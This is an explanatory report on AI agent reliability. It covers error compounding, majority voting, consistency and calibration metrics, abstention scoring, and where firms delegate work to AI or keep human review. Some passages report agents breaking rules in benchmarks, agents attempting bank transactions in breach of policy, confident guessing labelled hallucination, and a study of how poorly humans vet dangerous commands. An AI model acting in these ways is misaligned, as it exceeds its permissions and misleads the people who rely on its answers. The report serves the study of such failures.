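Horizons may also be much shorter in everyday work than in METR's tidy tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures that OpenAI and Google released about work inside the companies with extrapolations of METR's results. For the best models on 1 September 2026, the extrapolated horizon at 80% success was 26.7 hours. Naam puts that at 133 times OpenAI's estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. However, Naam derived the 26.7 hours from a separate index of AI capabilities, not from METR's measurements, and the companies' figures may be lower because employees ask for vague or impossible things. Even if the true gap is a tenth as large, a company would be unwise to plan its work around a benchmark horizon.

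### Checking, recovering and voting

Errors compound only if they aren't corrected before the next step. Suppose a system errs on 1% of steps in a 100-step task. If an automatic check catches 90% of these errors and the system gets those steps right on the second try, the rate of uncorrected errors falls to 0.1% per step and the success rate for the whole task rises from 37% to 90%. Ord's analysis implies that dividing the hazard by ten at every point makes the horizon ten times longer at every success rate, whatever the shape of the curve.

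Frequent checks also save work. With one perfect check at the end, the system needs 2.7 attempts on average to complete the 100-step task, or about 270 steps. With a perfect check after every step, it needs about 101. For a 1,000-step task, checking only at the end would take about 23,000 attempts, or 23 million steps, compared with about 1,010 steps when checking after each one. Programmers can check their work this often with little effort by running automatic tests, and an office can do so by having software compare each invoice total with the purchase order.

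An agent may also notice an old mistake later and go back to fix it. This is less efficient, because the agent has to redo any work that depended on the mistake, and it works only while the mistake is reversible. The office's system can correct a wrong account number at any time before the bank sends the money. If the office can do only one careful check per invoice, that check should come just before payment, when it can still catch errors from all the earlier steps.

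Where no separate check exists, several attempts can serve as a check on each other. If three independent attempts are each right 95% of the time, the majority is right whenever at least two of them are:

0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 = 0.99275

Voting therefore raises the success rate from 95% to 99.3%, for three times the cost.

Majority voting works much better on single steps than on whole tasks. If each attempt at a step is right 99% of the time, a majority of three is right 99.97% of the time, so a system that votes at every step completes 97% of 100-step tasks. If it instead runs the whole task three times and votes on the results, each run has only a 37% chance of being right, and the right answer wins a majority just 30% of the time. This is worse than a single run because voting makes the more common outcome even more common, and here that outcome is failure. Wrong answers to a long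 task may all differ, in which case two matching answers suggest a correct result, but most votes would still produce no majority.

Shared errors weaken voting at any level. Suppose half of the 5% of errors come from questions that mislead every copy of the model in the same way, and the other half are independent. A majority vote of three is then right 97.3% of the time, compared with 99.3% if all errors were independent. Adding more voters barely helps, because every copy is still wrong on the misleading 2.5% of questions, which limits the success rate to 97.5%.

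METR's data suggest that correlated failures are a serious problem for AI agents. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, an agent either succeeded every time or failed every time. That figure would have been about 60% if the runs had failed independently at the rates METR's curve predicts for tasks of that length. Usually, then, an agent that fails a task once will fail it again, so a vote among its copies will fail too. Voters that use different models or have different information are more likely to disagree in ways that expose errors.

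### A million steps without a mistake

In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues showed that step-by-step voting can work over more than a million steps when conditions suit it. Their paper, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and their system made all 1,048,575 moves for 20 disks correctly.

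The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model by the standards of the time. They split the puzzle into single moves and made a fresh request to the model for each, giving it the current position, the previous move and the rule for choosing the next one. For every move, they collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. Before counting, they threw out answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because they thought the reasoning behind those answers was probably wrong too.

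A lead of three votes is a much stronger requirement than it sounds. If each answer is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong answers agree, the chance that the right one is first to lead by *m* votes is

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*m*)

If the model errs once in 500 moves, it would make about 2,100 mistakes over the whole puzzle without voting. With a three-vote lead, the chance of choosing a wrong move falls to about 8 in a billion, and the chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves correctly is 99.2%. Each extra vote of lead cuts the error rate by another factor of 500, so a puzzle 500 times as long would need a lead of only four for about the same chance of success. The lead needed for a given reliability therefore grows very slowly with the length of the task.

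The formula assumes that errors are independent, and the puzzle fits that assumption unusually well. Every move has exactly one right answer under the rule, and the answers are short enough for a program to check immediately whether two of them match. The current position and the last move contain everything the model needs, so it doesn't need a record of what happened half a million moves ago, and the kind of clutter that hurt Qwen3-8B doesn't build up. The researchers also supplied the solution method, so the model only had to apply it. In a week-long software project, by contrast, much of the difficulty lies in working out what the steps should be.

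Some of the office's payment work, such as copying an account number or comparing two totals, can be split up in the same way, but deciding whether to believe an email about a supplier's new bank account can't. Even thirty copies of a model would probably all accept the same convincing forgery, so the office would do better to phone the supplier on a number it already has.

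## Measuring reliability and knowing which answers to trust

A system that always fails on the same invoices is easier to plan around than one that fails at random. Both may get 97% of the invoices right in a single test run, but running the same invoices several times will show the difference.

### One success in five tries, or five out of five

Take two systems that each succeed on 90% of attempts. The steady system always gets the same nine tasks in ten right and always fails the tenth. The erratic system has a 90% chance on every task, independently each time. Researchers tell such systems apart with two measures. *Pass@k* is the share of tasks that a system gets right in at least one of *k* tries, and *pass^k* is the share that it gets right in all *k*. For a task on which each try independently succeeds with probability *p*,

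pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^*k* = *p*^*k*

and the score for a whole benchmark is the average over its tasks.

| | One try | At least one success in 5 tries | Success in all 5 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady system | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Erratic system | 90% | 99.999% | 59% |

Each measure suits a different kind of work. A programmer whose tests reject any broken program can run the erratic system until something passes, and will need more than five tries only once in 100,000 tasks. An airline can't do that with an agent that answers customers, because nobody checks the answers and each customer gets only one. If five customers ask for the same refund, the erratic system handles all five correctly only 59% of the time. The programmer will therefore think the erratic system is more capable, while the airline will prefer the steady one, even though their success rates are equal. Pan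 and colleagues recommend reporting how often a system succeeds in all *k* tries.

Real agents fall between these extremes. In METR's tests, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its 50% time horizon, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on each try at the mixed tasks, it would get 66% of all these tasks right at least once in METR's six tries and 34% right every time. If it had a 50% chance on every task, the figures would be 98% and 1.6%. So GPT-5 is closer to the steady system, and its 50% success rate depends mostly on which tasks it can do and less on luck.

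Six runs are too few to show that a system always gets a task right, since a system with a 90% chance of success on each run will get all six right 53% of the time.

### Twelve measures and 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues built the most detailed set of measurements so far. They turned their four criteria (consistency, robustness, predictability and limited harm, which they call safety) into twelve metrics, each running from 0 to 1. They tested agents based on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026.

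The agents worked on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an assistant to browse the web, read files and run code. In τ-bench's airline tasks, the agent acts as a customer service representative who talks to a simulated customer, looks up bookings and changes or refunds them. Rabanser and colleagues used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. Each agent attempted each task five times, with the temperature, which controls how random the output is, set to zero where the model allowed it.

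| Criterion | What they measured | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same result each time | (2*p̂* − 1)², averaged over tasks, where *p̂* is the share of the five runs that succeeded |
| | Same kinds of action, and same order of actions (two metrics) | 1 minus the average difference between pairs of runs |
| | Same use of time, money and computation | exp(−CV), where CV is the average ratio of standard deviation to mean |
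| Robustness | Tool failures, changed data formats, reworded instructions (three metrics) | Accuracy under the change divided by normal accuracy, up to a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy |
| | Discrimination | The chance that a random success had a higher confidence score than a random failure |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is confidence and *y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
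| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks on which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the violations, counting low as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1 |

Overall reliability is the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, with the Brier score used for predictability. The separate safety score is 1 − (1 − compliance)(1 − harm), where the subtracted product is how often an agent breaks a rule times how bad the violations are. An agent can get a high safety score despite a good many violations. One that broke a rule on 4% of tasks scored 0.98.

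The formula for how consistently an agent gets the same result scores a task 1 if the agent succeeds in all five runs, 0.36 if it succeeds in four, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. A task that it fails in all five also scores 1, because the metric excludes accuracy by design. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, an earlier version of the formula mistakenly gave zero to every task with mixed results. Accounts from before the correction therefore give lower figures, between 30% and 75%. The corrected scores, averaged over the two benchmarks, range from 0.55 to 0.87.

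Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability rose only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose steeply. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA. The researchers suggest that τ-bench leaves an agent fewer ways to go wrong because its tools are fixed, while an agent on the open web can follow any number of paths.

Calibration and compliance improved most, while consistency improved little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in every run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit even when the result is right. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, which is a problem for an office that wants to automate payments.

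Two models from opposite ends of the period show the pattern on τ-bench. Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, was right 20.5% of the time and scored 0.74 for consistency, according to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, was right 79.5% of the time and scored 0.84, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for that model. Accuracy almost quadrupled, while consistency rose by 0.10. The safety score rose from 0.55 to 0.96. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 was right 62.8% of the time and scored only 0.61 for consistency.

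Reworded instructions caused more trouble than technical faults. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each task the way a hurried person might type it, with abbreviations, typos and missing words, and several models did noticeably worse on GAIA. Most agents coped well with simulated faults such as timeouts and server errors, but that test was mild. The testing software triggered a fault on 20% of calls, then allowed up to three recovery attempts with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success, so only about 2% of calls failed permanently.

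The tracker's newest models are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. The tracker has no results for the GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models that followed.

### Would a capable enough agent be reliable anyway?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that two agents with the same accuracy can differ in ways that determine whether anyone should deploy them. For example, developers can fix a known set of failing tasks far more easily than failures that change from run to run. They accept that perfect accuracy would make an agent reliable, since an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent and can truthfully report 100% confidence every time. But they consider this irrelevant to current agents, which are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They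 expect agents to remain imperfect for a long time because researchers keep making harder benchmarks.

For the objection to hold, an agent doing unsupervised, high-stakes work would need three to five nines of accuracy, according to Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan in *New Paper*, a post about the first version of the study. They doubted that agents based on language models were on course to get there. They conceded that a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years, but they don't expect progress to be linear, because they think each tenfold cut in unreliability will be as hard as the last. Karpathy's march of nines has the same premise.

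How far reliability lags depends on the scale used. Between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5, the failure rate on τ-bench fell by 74%, from 79.5% to 20.5%. Overall reliability rose from 0.70 to 0.89, which cut the shortfall from a perfect score by 63%. On this scale, reliability still lags, but by much less than "small improvements" suggests. The GAIA results support the study's conclusion better.

The consistency metric may also make progress look slower than it is. When an agent goes from never solving a task to solving it in three runs out of five, its score on that task falls from 1 to 0.04. An improving agent has to pass through this stage on many tasks before it can solve them every time. Princeton's table of results fits that account:

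| Average accuracy | Number of agents | Consistency of results |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 1 | 0.80 |
| 28% to 71% | 10 | 0.55 to 0.73 |
| 75% to 80% | 4 | 0.81 to 0.87 |

The weakest agent nearly always fails and the four strongest usually succeed, so all five are consistent. With only 15 agents, the pattern could be partly chance, but it suggests that consistency may rise faster from now on than it did over the past two years.

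The strongest agents' failures are also less random than the word "inconsistent" implies. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every task would average 0.49 on this metric over five runs. The most accurate agent in the table, at 80.0%, scored 0.85, so most of its failures must have been repeated failures on the same tasks. This agrees with METR's results for GPT-5.

Rabanser and colleagues list other limits. Two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and each agent used only one scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its turns. They used GPT-4o to identify which rules the agents had broken, and its output may be unreliable. The choice of metrics is partly subjective. They set the temperature to zero, which removes one source of variation, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use. With only 26 tasks in τ-bench, a single task moves accuracy by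 nearly four percentage points.

They also agree that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming assistant that offers the same ideas every time would score highly for consistency but be poor at its job. Bad ideas do little harm in brainstorming, and users who can discard them want variety.

### Calibration and discrimination

Repeated runs show which test tasks an agent fails, but an office needs to know whether the agent has handled a new invoice correctly. Even a perfectly consistent system is a risk unless someone can recognise the tasks it gets wrong. The simplest warning would be the system's own statement of how confident it is.

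A system's stated confidence is useful only if it has two properties. *Calibration* means that stated confidence matches how often the system is right, so answers given with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. *Discrimination* is how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. A discrimination score of 1 means that every right answer had higher confidence than every wrong one, and random confidence scores would give 0.5.

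A system can have either property without the other. Suppose the office's system reports 97% confidence in every payment and is right on 97% of them. Its calibration is perfect, but the office learns nothing about which payments to check. If it instead correctly reports 99.95% on the routine four-fifths of payments and 85% on the rest, its calibration is no better, but the office now knows which payments to give to a clerk. Discrimination can also help without calibration. If the system reported 60% and 40% for the same two groups, both numbers would be badly wrong, but the office could still use them to sort payments once it had checked a sample from each group.

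The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, so it is a poor guide to this difference. The system that reports 97% every time scores 0.971 and the one that sorts the invoices scores 0.974, although only the second is fit to pay any invoices without a check. Rabanser and colleagues report calibration and discrimination separately, but include only the Brier score in their overall figure.

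To get the confidence scores, they asked each agent to rate its own work from 0 to 100 after every task. Researchers have more sophisticated methods, such as inspecting a model's internal probabilities, but companies that rent access to leading models usually can't use them. Recent models, especially Claude models, rated themselves much more accurately on average, but nearly all were still overconfident on τ-bench.

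Discrimination improved on τ-bench but did not change on GAIA, and some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Averaged over both benchmarks, discrimination scores range from 0.54 to 0.75. The most accurate agent scores lowest, at 0.54, barely better than chance. Its Brier score is 0.81, and it would have done better, scoring 0.84, by reporting 80% confidence every time.

The agent with the best discrimination score, 0.75, was right about 75% of the time, so it failed on about 25 tasks in 100. If its confidence scores follow bell curves, an office that handed the 25 tasks with the lowest scores to a person would catch about 12 of those failures, compared with 6 if it picked tasks at random. This would be a real help with letters, but the remaining 75 tasks would still contain about 13 errors, which is far too many for payments.

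### What a user gains by seeing the gaps

Gans used the January 2026 model of scattered known points to work out how much this kind of warning is worth. Tasks lie along a line, and between the known points the correct answer wanders at random, so that the answers to two tasks tend to differ more the further apart the tasks are. The AI's best guess is a straight line between the nearest known answers on either side. For a task at distance *d* from one end of a gap of length *X*, its expected squared error is

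σ² = *d*(*X* − *d*) / *X*

The error is zero at a known point, rises to *X*/4 in the middle of the gap, and averages *X*/6 over the whole gap.

On the bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres, a benchmark with one question per span would have an average span of 5 metres and an average error of 5/6, or 0.83. Users experience an average span of 6.8 metres, so their average error is 6.8/6, or 1.13.

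Each answer is worth 1 − σ²/*q*, where the stakes parameter *q* is larger when mistakes matter less, and doing without the AI is worth 0. At *q* = 1, a user can tolerate an average span of up to 6 metres. The AI appears to be worth 0.17 per task on the benchmark, but it loses 0.13 per task in use. A user who can't tell one span from another is therefore better off without the AI.

Now suppose the user can see where the known points are. The AI is always worth using on the short spans, because the error there never exceeds 0.5. On the long spans, it is worth using only within about 1.2 metres of either end.

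| User, at *q* = 1 | Share of tasks given to the AI | Average value per task |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the benchmark and uses the AI for everything | 100% | −0.13 |
| Knows the true average error but can't see the gaps | 0% | 0 |
| Sees the gaps | 43% | +0.24 |

The AI and the stakes are the same in all three rows. Two offices could therefore disagree completely about how capable a system is because only one of them knows where it fails.

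Gans proves a more general version, in which the known points fall at random with an average of λ per unit of distance. The average gap is then 1/λ, but the average task falls in a gap of 2/λ, because long gaps contain more tasks. The expected error is 1/(3λ), and a user who can't see the gaps should adopt the AI only if *q* is at least that large. When *q* equals 1/(3λ), that user gains nothing from the AI, while one who can see the gaps would use it for about 61% of tasks and gain 0.34 per task on average. A user who can see the gaps gains something however high the stakes are, because some tasks always lie close enough to a known point.

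Adding known points helps, but the unevenness remains. If the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, the user still spends 80% of the time on the long ones. At *q* = 1, the AI is now worth 0.43 per task even to someone who can't see the gaps. Seeing them adds no value, because no task is bad enough to refuse. But if the stakes double, so that *q* falls to 0.5, every value in the table returns to what it was. A better model can therefore feel unreliable again when people give it more serious work.

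Developers could also space the known points more evenly, for example by collecting training data where the model is weakest. With the original number of points, spans of exactly 5 metres would reduce the user's average error to 0.83 and make the AI worth using at *q* = 1, even without warnings about gaps.

Gans doesn't fit this theoretical model to any real system. Real tasks vary in many ways at once, and nobody knows exactly where a system's gaps are. Gans allows for warnings that are only roughly right, which give part of the benefit. He also allows for users who learn from experience where the AI works, though they learn slowly when tasks differ in many ways. The discrimination scores in Rabanser and colleagues' study suggest that the agents' own warnings are still rough.

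### Declining to answer

A system that can judge its own chance of being right could use that judgment to *abstain*, which means declining to answer or act when its confidence is too low. Pan and colleagues argue that a system behaves reliably, and should get credit for it, when it notices that its reasoning is incomplete and then stops or passes the case to a person.

Most tests give no credit for saying "I don't know". If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer earns nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, so a model scores highest by always guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* attributes much of the confident invention that people call hallucination to the use of this kind of scoring in both training and testing.

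The proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. A right answer earns 1, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is the confidence that the job requires. A model with a chance *c* of being right can then expect

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

from answering. This is above zero exactly when *c* is larger than *t*, so the best policy is to answer above that confidence and decline below it.

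| Confidence required, *t* | Points lost for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |
| 99.9% | 999 |

The penalty is the ratio of the loss from an error to the gain from a success, and *t* is the required success rate applied to a single answer. The penalty is $5/$20, or 0.25, for the office's letters and about 1,000 for unchecked payments. The same model should therefore attempt nearly every letter but decline any payment it is not almost certain to get right. Santosh Vempala, one of the four researchers, calls this "behavioral calibration" in a talk on *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, and points out that the target can change with the context.

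A penalty for wrong answers changes when a model should answer, but the model still needs to estimate its chance of being right accurately. These estimates are harder to check as the stakes rise, because higher stakes require higher confidence. A few dozen answers are enough to check a model's claims of 80% confidence, but checking claims of 99.9% takes about 3,000 answers without an error, as with the office's payments. Abstention is therefore easiest to trust in work where mistakes do little harm.

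Leading models differ enormously in how readily they guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, tests this with questions of fact in AA-Omniscience. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), it reported these rates:

| Model | Effort setting | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum | 59% |
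| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Not stated | 4% |

Artificial Analysis calls this figure the "hallucination rate". It covers only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, and gives the share on which the model guessed instead of admitting that it didn't know. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% therefore doesn't mean that 59% of its answers were wrong. A model that answered 99 questions in 100 correctly and guessed wrongly on the last would have a rate of 100%. Lucky guesses don't count towards the rate, because they are scored as correct.

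The effect on a user also depends on how many questions the model can answer correctly. Suppose two models each answer 50 of 100 questions correctly, so both score 50 on a test that counts only correct answers. The first has a guessing rate of 59% and the second a rate of 4%. The first gives about 30 wrong answers and declines 20 questions, so 63% of the answers it gives are right. The second gives two wrong answers and declines 48 questions, so 96% of its answers are right.

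For the office's letters, each wrong answer carries a penalty of 0.25. The frequent guesser then scores about 43 and the cautious model 49.5, so the office might hardly notice the difference. For work that needs 90% confidence, the penalty is 9, and the frequent guesser scores about −216 while the cautious model scores 32.

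## Where AI is trusted to act and where people still check

By this scoring, an office could let either model handle its letters but not its payments. If the harm from errors decides how people use AI, then in real workplaces we should see AI acting alone on tasks where mistakes do little harm or are easy to catch, and people checking its work where mistakes do serious harm and are hard to undo.

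### Drafting and brainstorming

A bad draft usually wastes only a few minutes, because the person who asked for it reads it before anyone else. They also know what it was supposed to say, so they can check it quickly.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang asked 453 professionals to do writing tasks such as press releases, short reports and delicate emails, and gave a random half of them access to ChatGPT. Those with access took 40% less time, and graders rated their work 18% higher. ChatGPT was far weaker then and often made things up, but the tasks were short and depended little on exact facts.

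The June edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, which tracks how people use its Claude models, shows that supervision depends heavily on the product (Anthropic, 2026). When people produce a blog post or article, the median conversation in Anthropic's chat products has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session in Claude Code, an agent built mainly for programming, has a single human prompt. The requests are similar and a bad blog post does the same harm either way, so the harm from errors can't explain the difference. Claude Code users are probably more used to delegating, and they may still read the finished article before publishing it.

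Variety is useful in brainstorming, though it would be a serious fault in an agent that approves refunds. If one idea in 20 is worth using, 20 independent ideas have a 64% chance of including at least one good one, while the same idea repeated 20 times has a 5% chance. Rabanser and colleagues therefore let users leave the consistency of an agent's steps out of its reliability score when the work is open-ended and creative.

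### Programming

A bug does almost no harm if a test catches it, but it can leak customers' data if it reaches a company's live systems. Long before AI agents arrived, programmers had easy ways to catch and undo mistakes. They used automated tests and review by colleagues to catch them, and version control to restore earlier copies of the code.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that coding agents are easier to trust than agents in law, medicine or finance, where checking an answer can take more work. The study sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as editing a file) made by customers' software through Anthropic's programming interface (API). Software engineering accounted for nearly half of them, and no other field for more than a few per cent. Programmers also tend to try new software first, so easier checking is probably only part of the explanation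 for software engineering's large share.

People supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. New users let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to approve fewer individual actions and step in when something looks wrong.

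Having people approve every action is a poor check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission requests they see. To test how carefully people read these requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated checker called auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

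Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on code they cared about. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would miss more than half. In the payments office, a 50-cent check that caught 13.6% of errors would leave the required success rate at 99.9%, no lower than with no check.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026, but it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems. This fits the expectation that people will keep checking AI's work where mistakes would do more harm.

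Companies are less settled on whether to let AI agents change production systems without human review. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on monthly surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat. Among firms that use autonomous agents, the share that already allowed such changes based on automated tests alone, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August.

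| Firms that use autonomous agents, August 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Already allow some unreviewed production changes | 32% |
| Are building towards it | 24% |
| Expect to keep human review for the foreseeable future | 42% |

The share expecting to keep human review had been only 20% in July. About 16% of the 140 August respondents worked at firms without autonomous agents. More of the August respondents than July respondents had the final say over buying AI, but among those who did, the share allowing or planning unreviewed changes also fell, from 88% to 61%.

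The two samples were separate groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, so the fall may not reflect companies in general. An earlier survey of 157 firms, reported in VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), put the share at about two-thirds. The share therefore went from two-thirds to 75% to 56% over a few months, and a good deal of that movement is probably noise. The costs of a bad production change can't have moved that much in a month, so any real change in the share must have had another cause.

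### Customer service

When a customer service agent makes a mistake, the customer is often the first person who could notice, but this check works better for some mistakes than for others. A passenger whose refund is too small will probably complain, but one whose refund is too large has little reason to. A customer who gets wrong advice may discover it only after acting on it.

In the Air Canada case, the tribunal ordered the airline to pay the passenger about C$650 in damages and rejected its suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Suppose a correct automated answer saves an airline C$5 in staff time. If every wrong answer cost the airline C$650, the chatbot would have to be right 99.2% of the time to break even. But if only one wrong answer in 100 led to such a payment, and the other 99 customers bore their own losses, the average cost to the airline would be C$6.50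 and the chatbot would have to be right only about 57% of the time.

A person who follows an AI's advice can also face a penalty. Rabanser and colleagues cite a New York City government chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. A business owner who acted on it would be breaking the law, even if the city were also responsible.

Companies nevertheless automate a lot of this work. The March edition of Anthropic's Economic Index (2026) noted that automated customer service, including help with payments and billing, is common in the company's API data. At the taxi company Lyft, agents handle simple issues and people take sensitive cases involving fraud or safety (Lorica, 2026, *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*), a division that closely follows error costs.

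But the check before launch is often weak. In VentureBeat's August survey, 61% of respondents whose firms test their AI before release said that at least one agent or AI feature had passed those tests and then failed in front of customers in the previous year. This is not a failure rate, because the surveys don't include how many interactions succeeded. It shows that many firms have accepted, knowingly or not, that customers will find some of the errors.

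### Financial operations

Errors in payments and accounts can be expensive and may go unnoticed until an audit or tax inspection. They can also carry forward, because each month's accounts start from the previous month's balances.

AccountingBench, a 2025 test by the research company Penrose, measured how well AI models could keep a real software company's books for a year. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) reports that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of a human accountant's after the first month. Later in the year, the balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. The models sometimes recorded transactions before they had all the relevant information, then made further errors when they tried to correct the accounts.

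Newer models still struggle with hard accounting tasks. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models on 160 tasks set in ten invented companies. The tasks included reconciling two sets of records and working out what a company owes at the end of a month. Experts wrote an average of about 14 pass-or-fail criteria for each task, and each model tried each task eight times.

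| Measure | Best result | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of criteria met | 56.4% | Claude Fable 5 |
| Tasks fully right at least once in eight tries | 21.5% | Muse Spark 1.1 |
| Tasks fully right in all eight tries | 2.6% | GPT-5.6 Sol |

Of the 160 tasks, 93 were never completed by any model. These figures understate how well AI does ordinary bookkeeping, because the researchers chose tasks on which three leading models had already scored badly. They also left out tasks that need a person's input, so a model could not ask when unsure, as a junior accountant would. The test dates from July 2026, before GPT-6 and Gemini 4.

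In a software vendor's benchmark from April 2026, reported by ERP News, AI models did the routine work of classifying transactions and making journal entries with more than 90% accuracy, but did much worse at closing the month's accounts.

The strongest models mostly fail in ways that are hard to spot. Benchek and colleagues classified 74 failures from the three best models. None came from misusing a tool, and faulty reasoning caused 59% to 79% of each model's failures. In one case, Claude Fable 5 treated a manager's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the charity was not yet free to spend.

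*MBABench-2.0* (2026) found the same pattern in financial spreadsheets. When Claude and GPT agents got the final figures wrong, the cause was misread instructions or poor professional judgement in 85% of attempts, and mistakes in building or delivering the spreadsheet in only 13%. For weaker agents, the shares were 52% and 47%. Software can easily flag a broken formula, but it's less likely to flag a payroll sheet that pays everyone a full month's salary twice a month, because the arithmetic is still correct.

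#### Pricing an audit in money

Theodoro and Theodoro (2026), in *Priced, not passed*, measured the cost of AI errors. They planted mistakes in the tax filings of simulated Brazilian companies and asked AI agents to find them. A missed mistake cost the company the fine or tax it could expect to pay, and a false alarm cost R$250 of professional time. They compared the agents with a program that checks filings against fixed rules.

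The program caught 93% of mechanical errors, such as duplicate entries, but none of those that needed judgement, such as private spending recorded as a business expense. The better of the two main agents caught 58% of each kind. Which of them lost less money depended on how likely the tax authority was to act on a judgement error:

| Chance of a tax penalty | Agent's average loss compared with the program's |
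|---|---|
| 5% | R$5,087 more |
| 15% | R$2,682 more |
| 40% | R$3,329 less |

The agent's answers are the same in all three rows. Here a higher error cost makes the AI look better, because it increases the penalty for the errors the program misses more than the penalty for the agent's mistakes. But only the first difference is statistically clear. The agents could also open a file that described the types of planted error, which probably inflated their results.

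In later tests without that flaw, a program with a few extra rules did better than every agent. With clean documents, the program lost an average of R$108 per company, compared with R$5,699 for the best agent. With badly scanned documents, the losses were much closer, at R$4,937 for the program and R$5,986 for the best agent.

Theodoro and Theodoro then combined an agent with the improved program on 60 new simulated companies. The agent found nine more real errors but raised 123 false alarms, so adding it saved money on average only if a false alarm cost less than about R$581. The cheapest arrangement they measured used the AI model only to transcribe scanned pages and left the program to find errors. They call these results exploratory because one of the study's validity checks failed.

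#### What accountants and banks allow

Accountants get clear benefits from AI when they remain responsible for the books. Murray (2025) reports that a study by Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie found that accountants who use AI serve more clients and close the books faster without a loss of quality. Public Accountant reports that they finish each monthly close 7.5 days sooner. Lorica reports that chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents help prepare credit memos at DBS Bank, but people are responsible for the final analysis.

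PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that large American banks adopted the same rule within one week in October: a customer's own AI agent may look at accounts but may not move money by itself. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* reports that banks had detected agents accessing accounts and attempting transactions in breach of bank policies.

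Letting agents read accounts but not make payments fits the error-cost explanation, since a wrong payment is harder to undo than a wrong account summary. But the banks may be worried mainly about fraud. Two industry leaders warn in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) that banks did not design their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer. Even an agent that never made a mistake would be a problem if the bank couldn't tell whether the customer had authorised it. *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026) suggests that digital identities for agents could solve many of these problems. If so, banks could relax the restriction even if the agents' success rates did not improve.

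### Does delegation follow risk?

Anthropic's autonomy study is the most direct attempt to measure whether people delegate less when the stakes are higher. Claude rated each tool call from 1 to 10 for risk (the harm if something went wrong) and for autonomy (how independently the agent seemed to be working). The researchers averaged the ratings within groups of similar actions.

| Type of action | Risk | Autonomy |
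|---|---|---|
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
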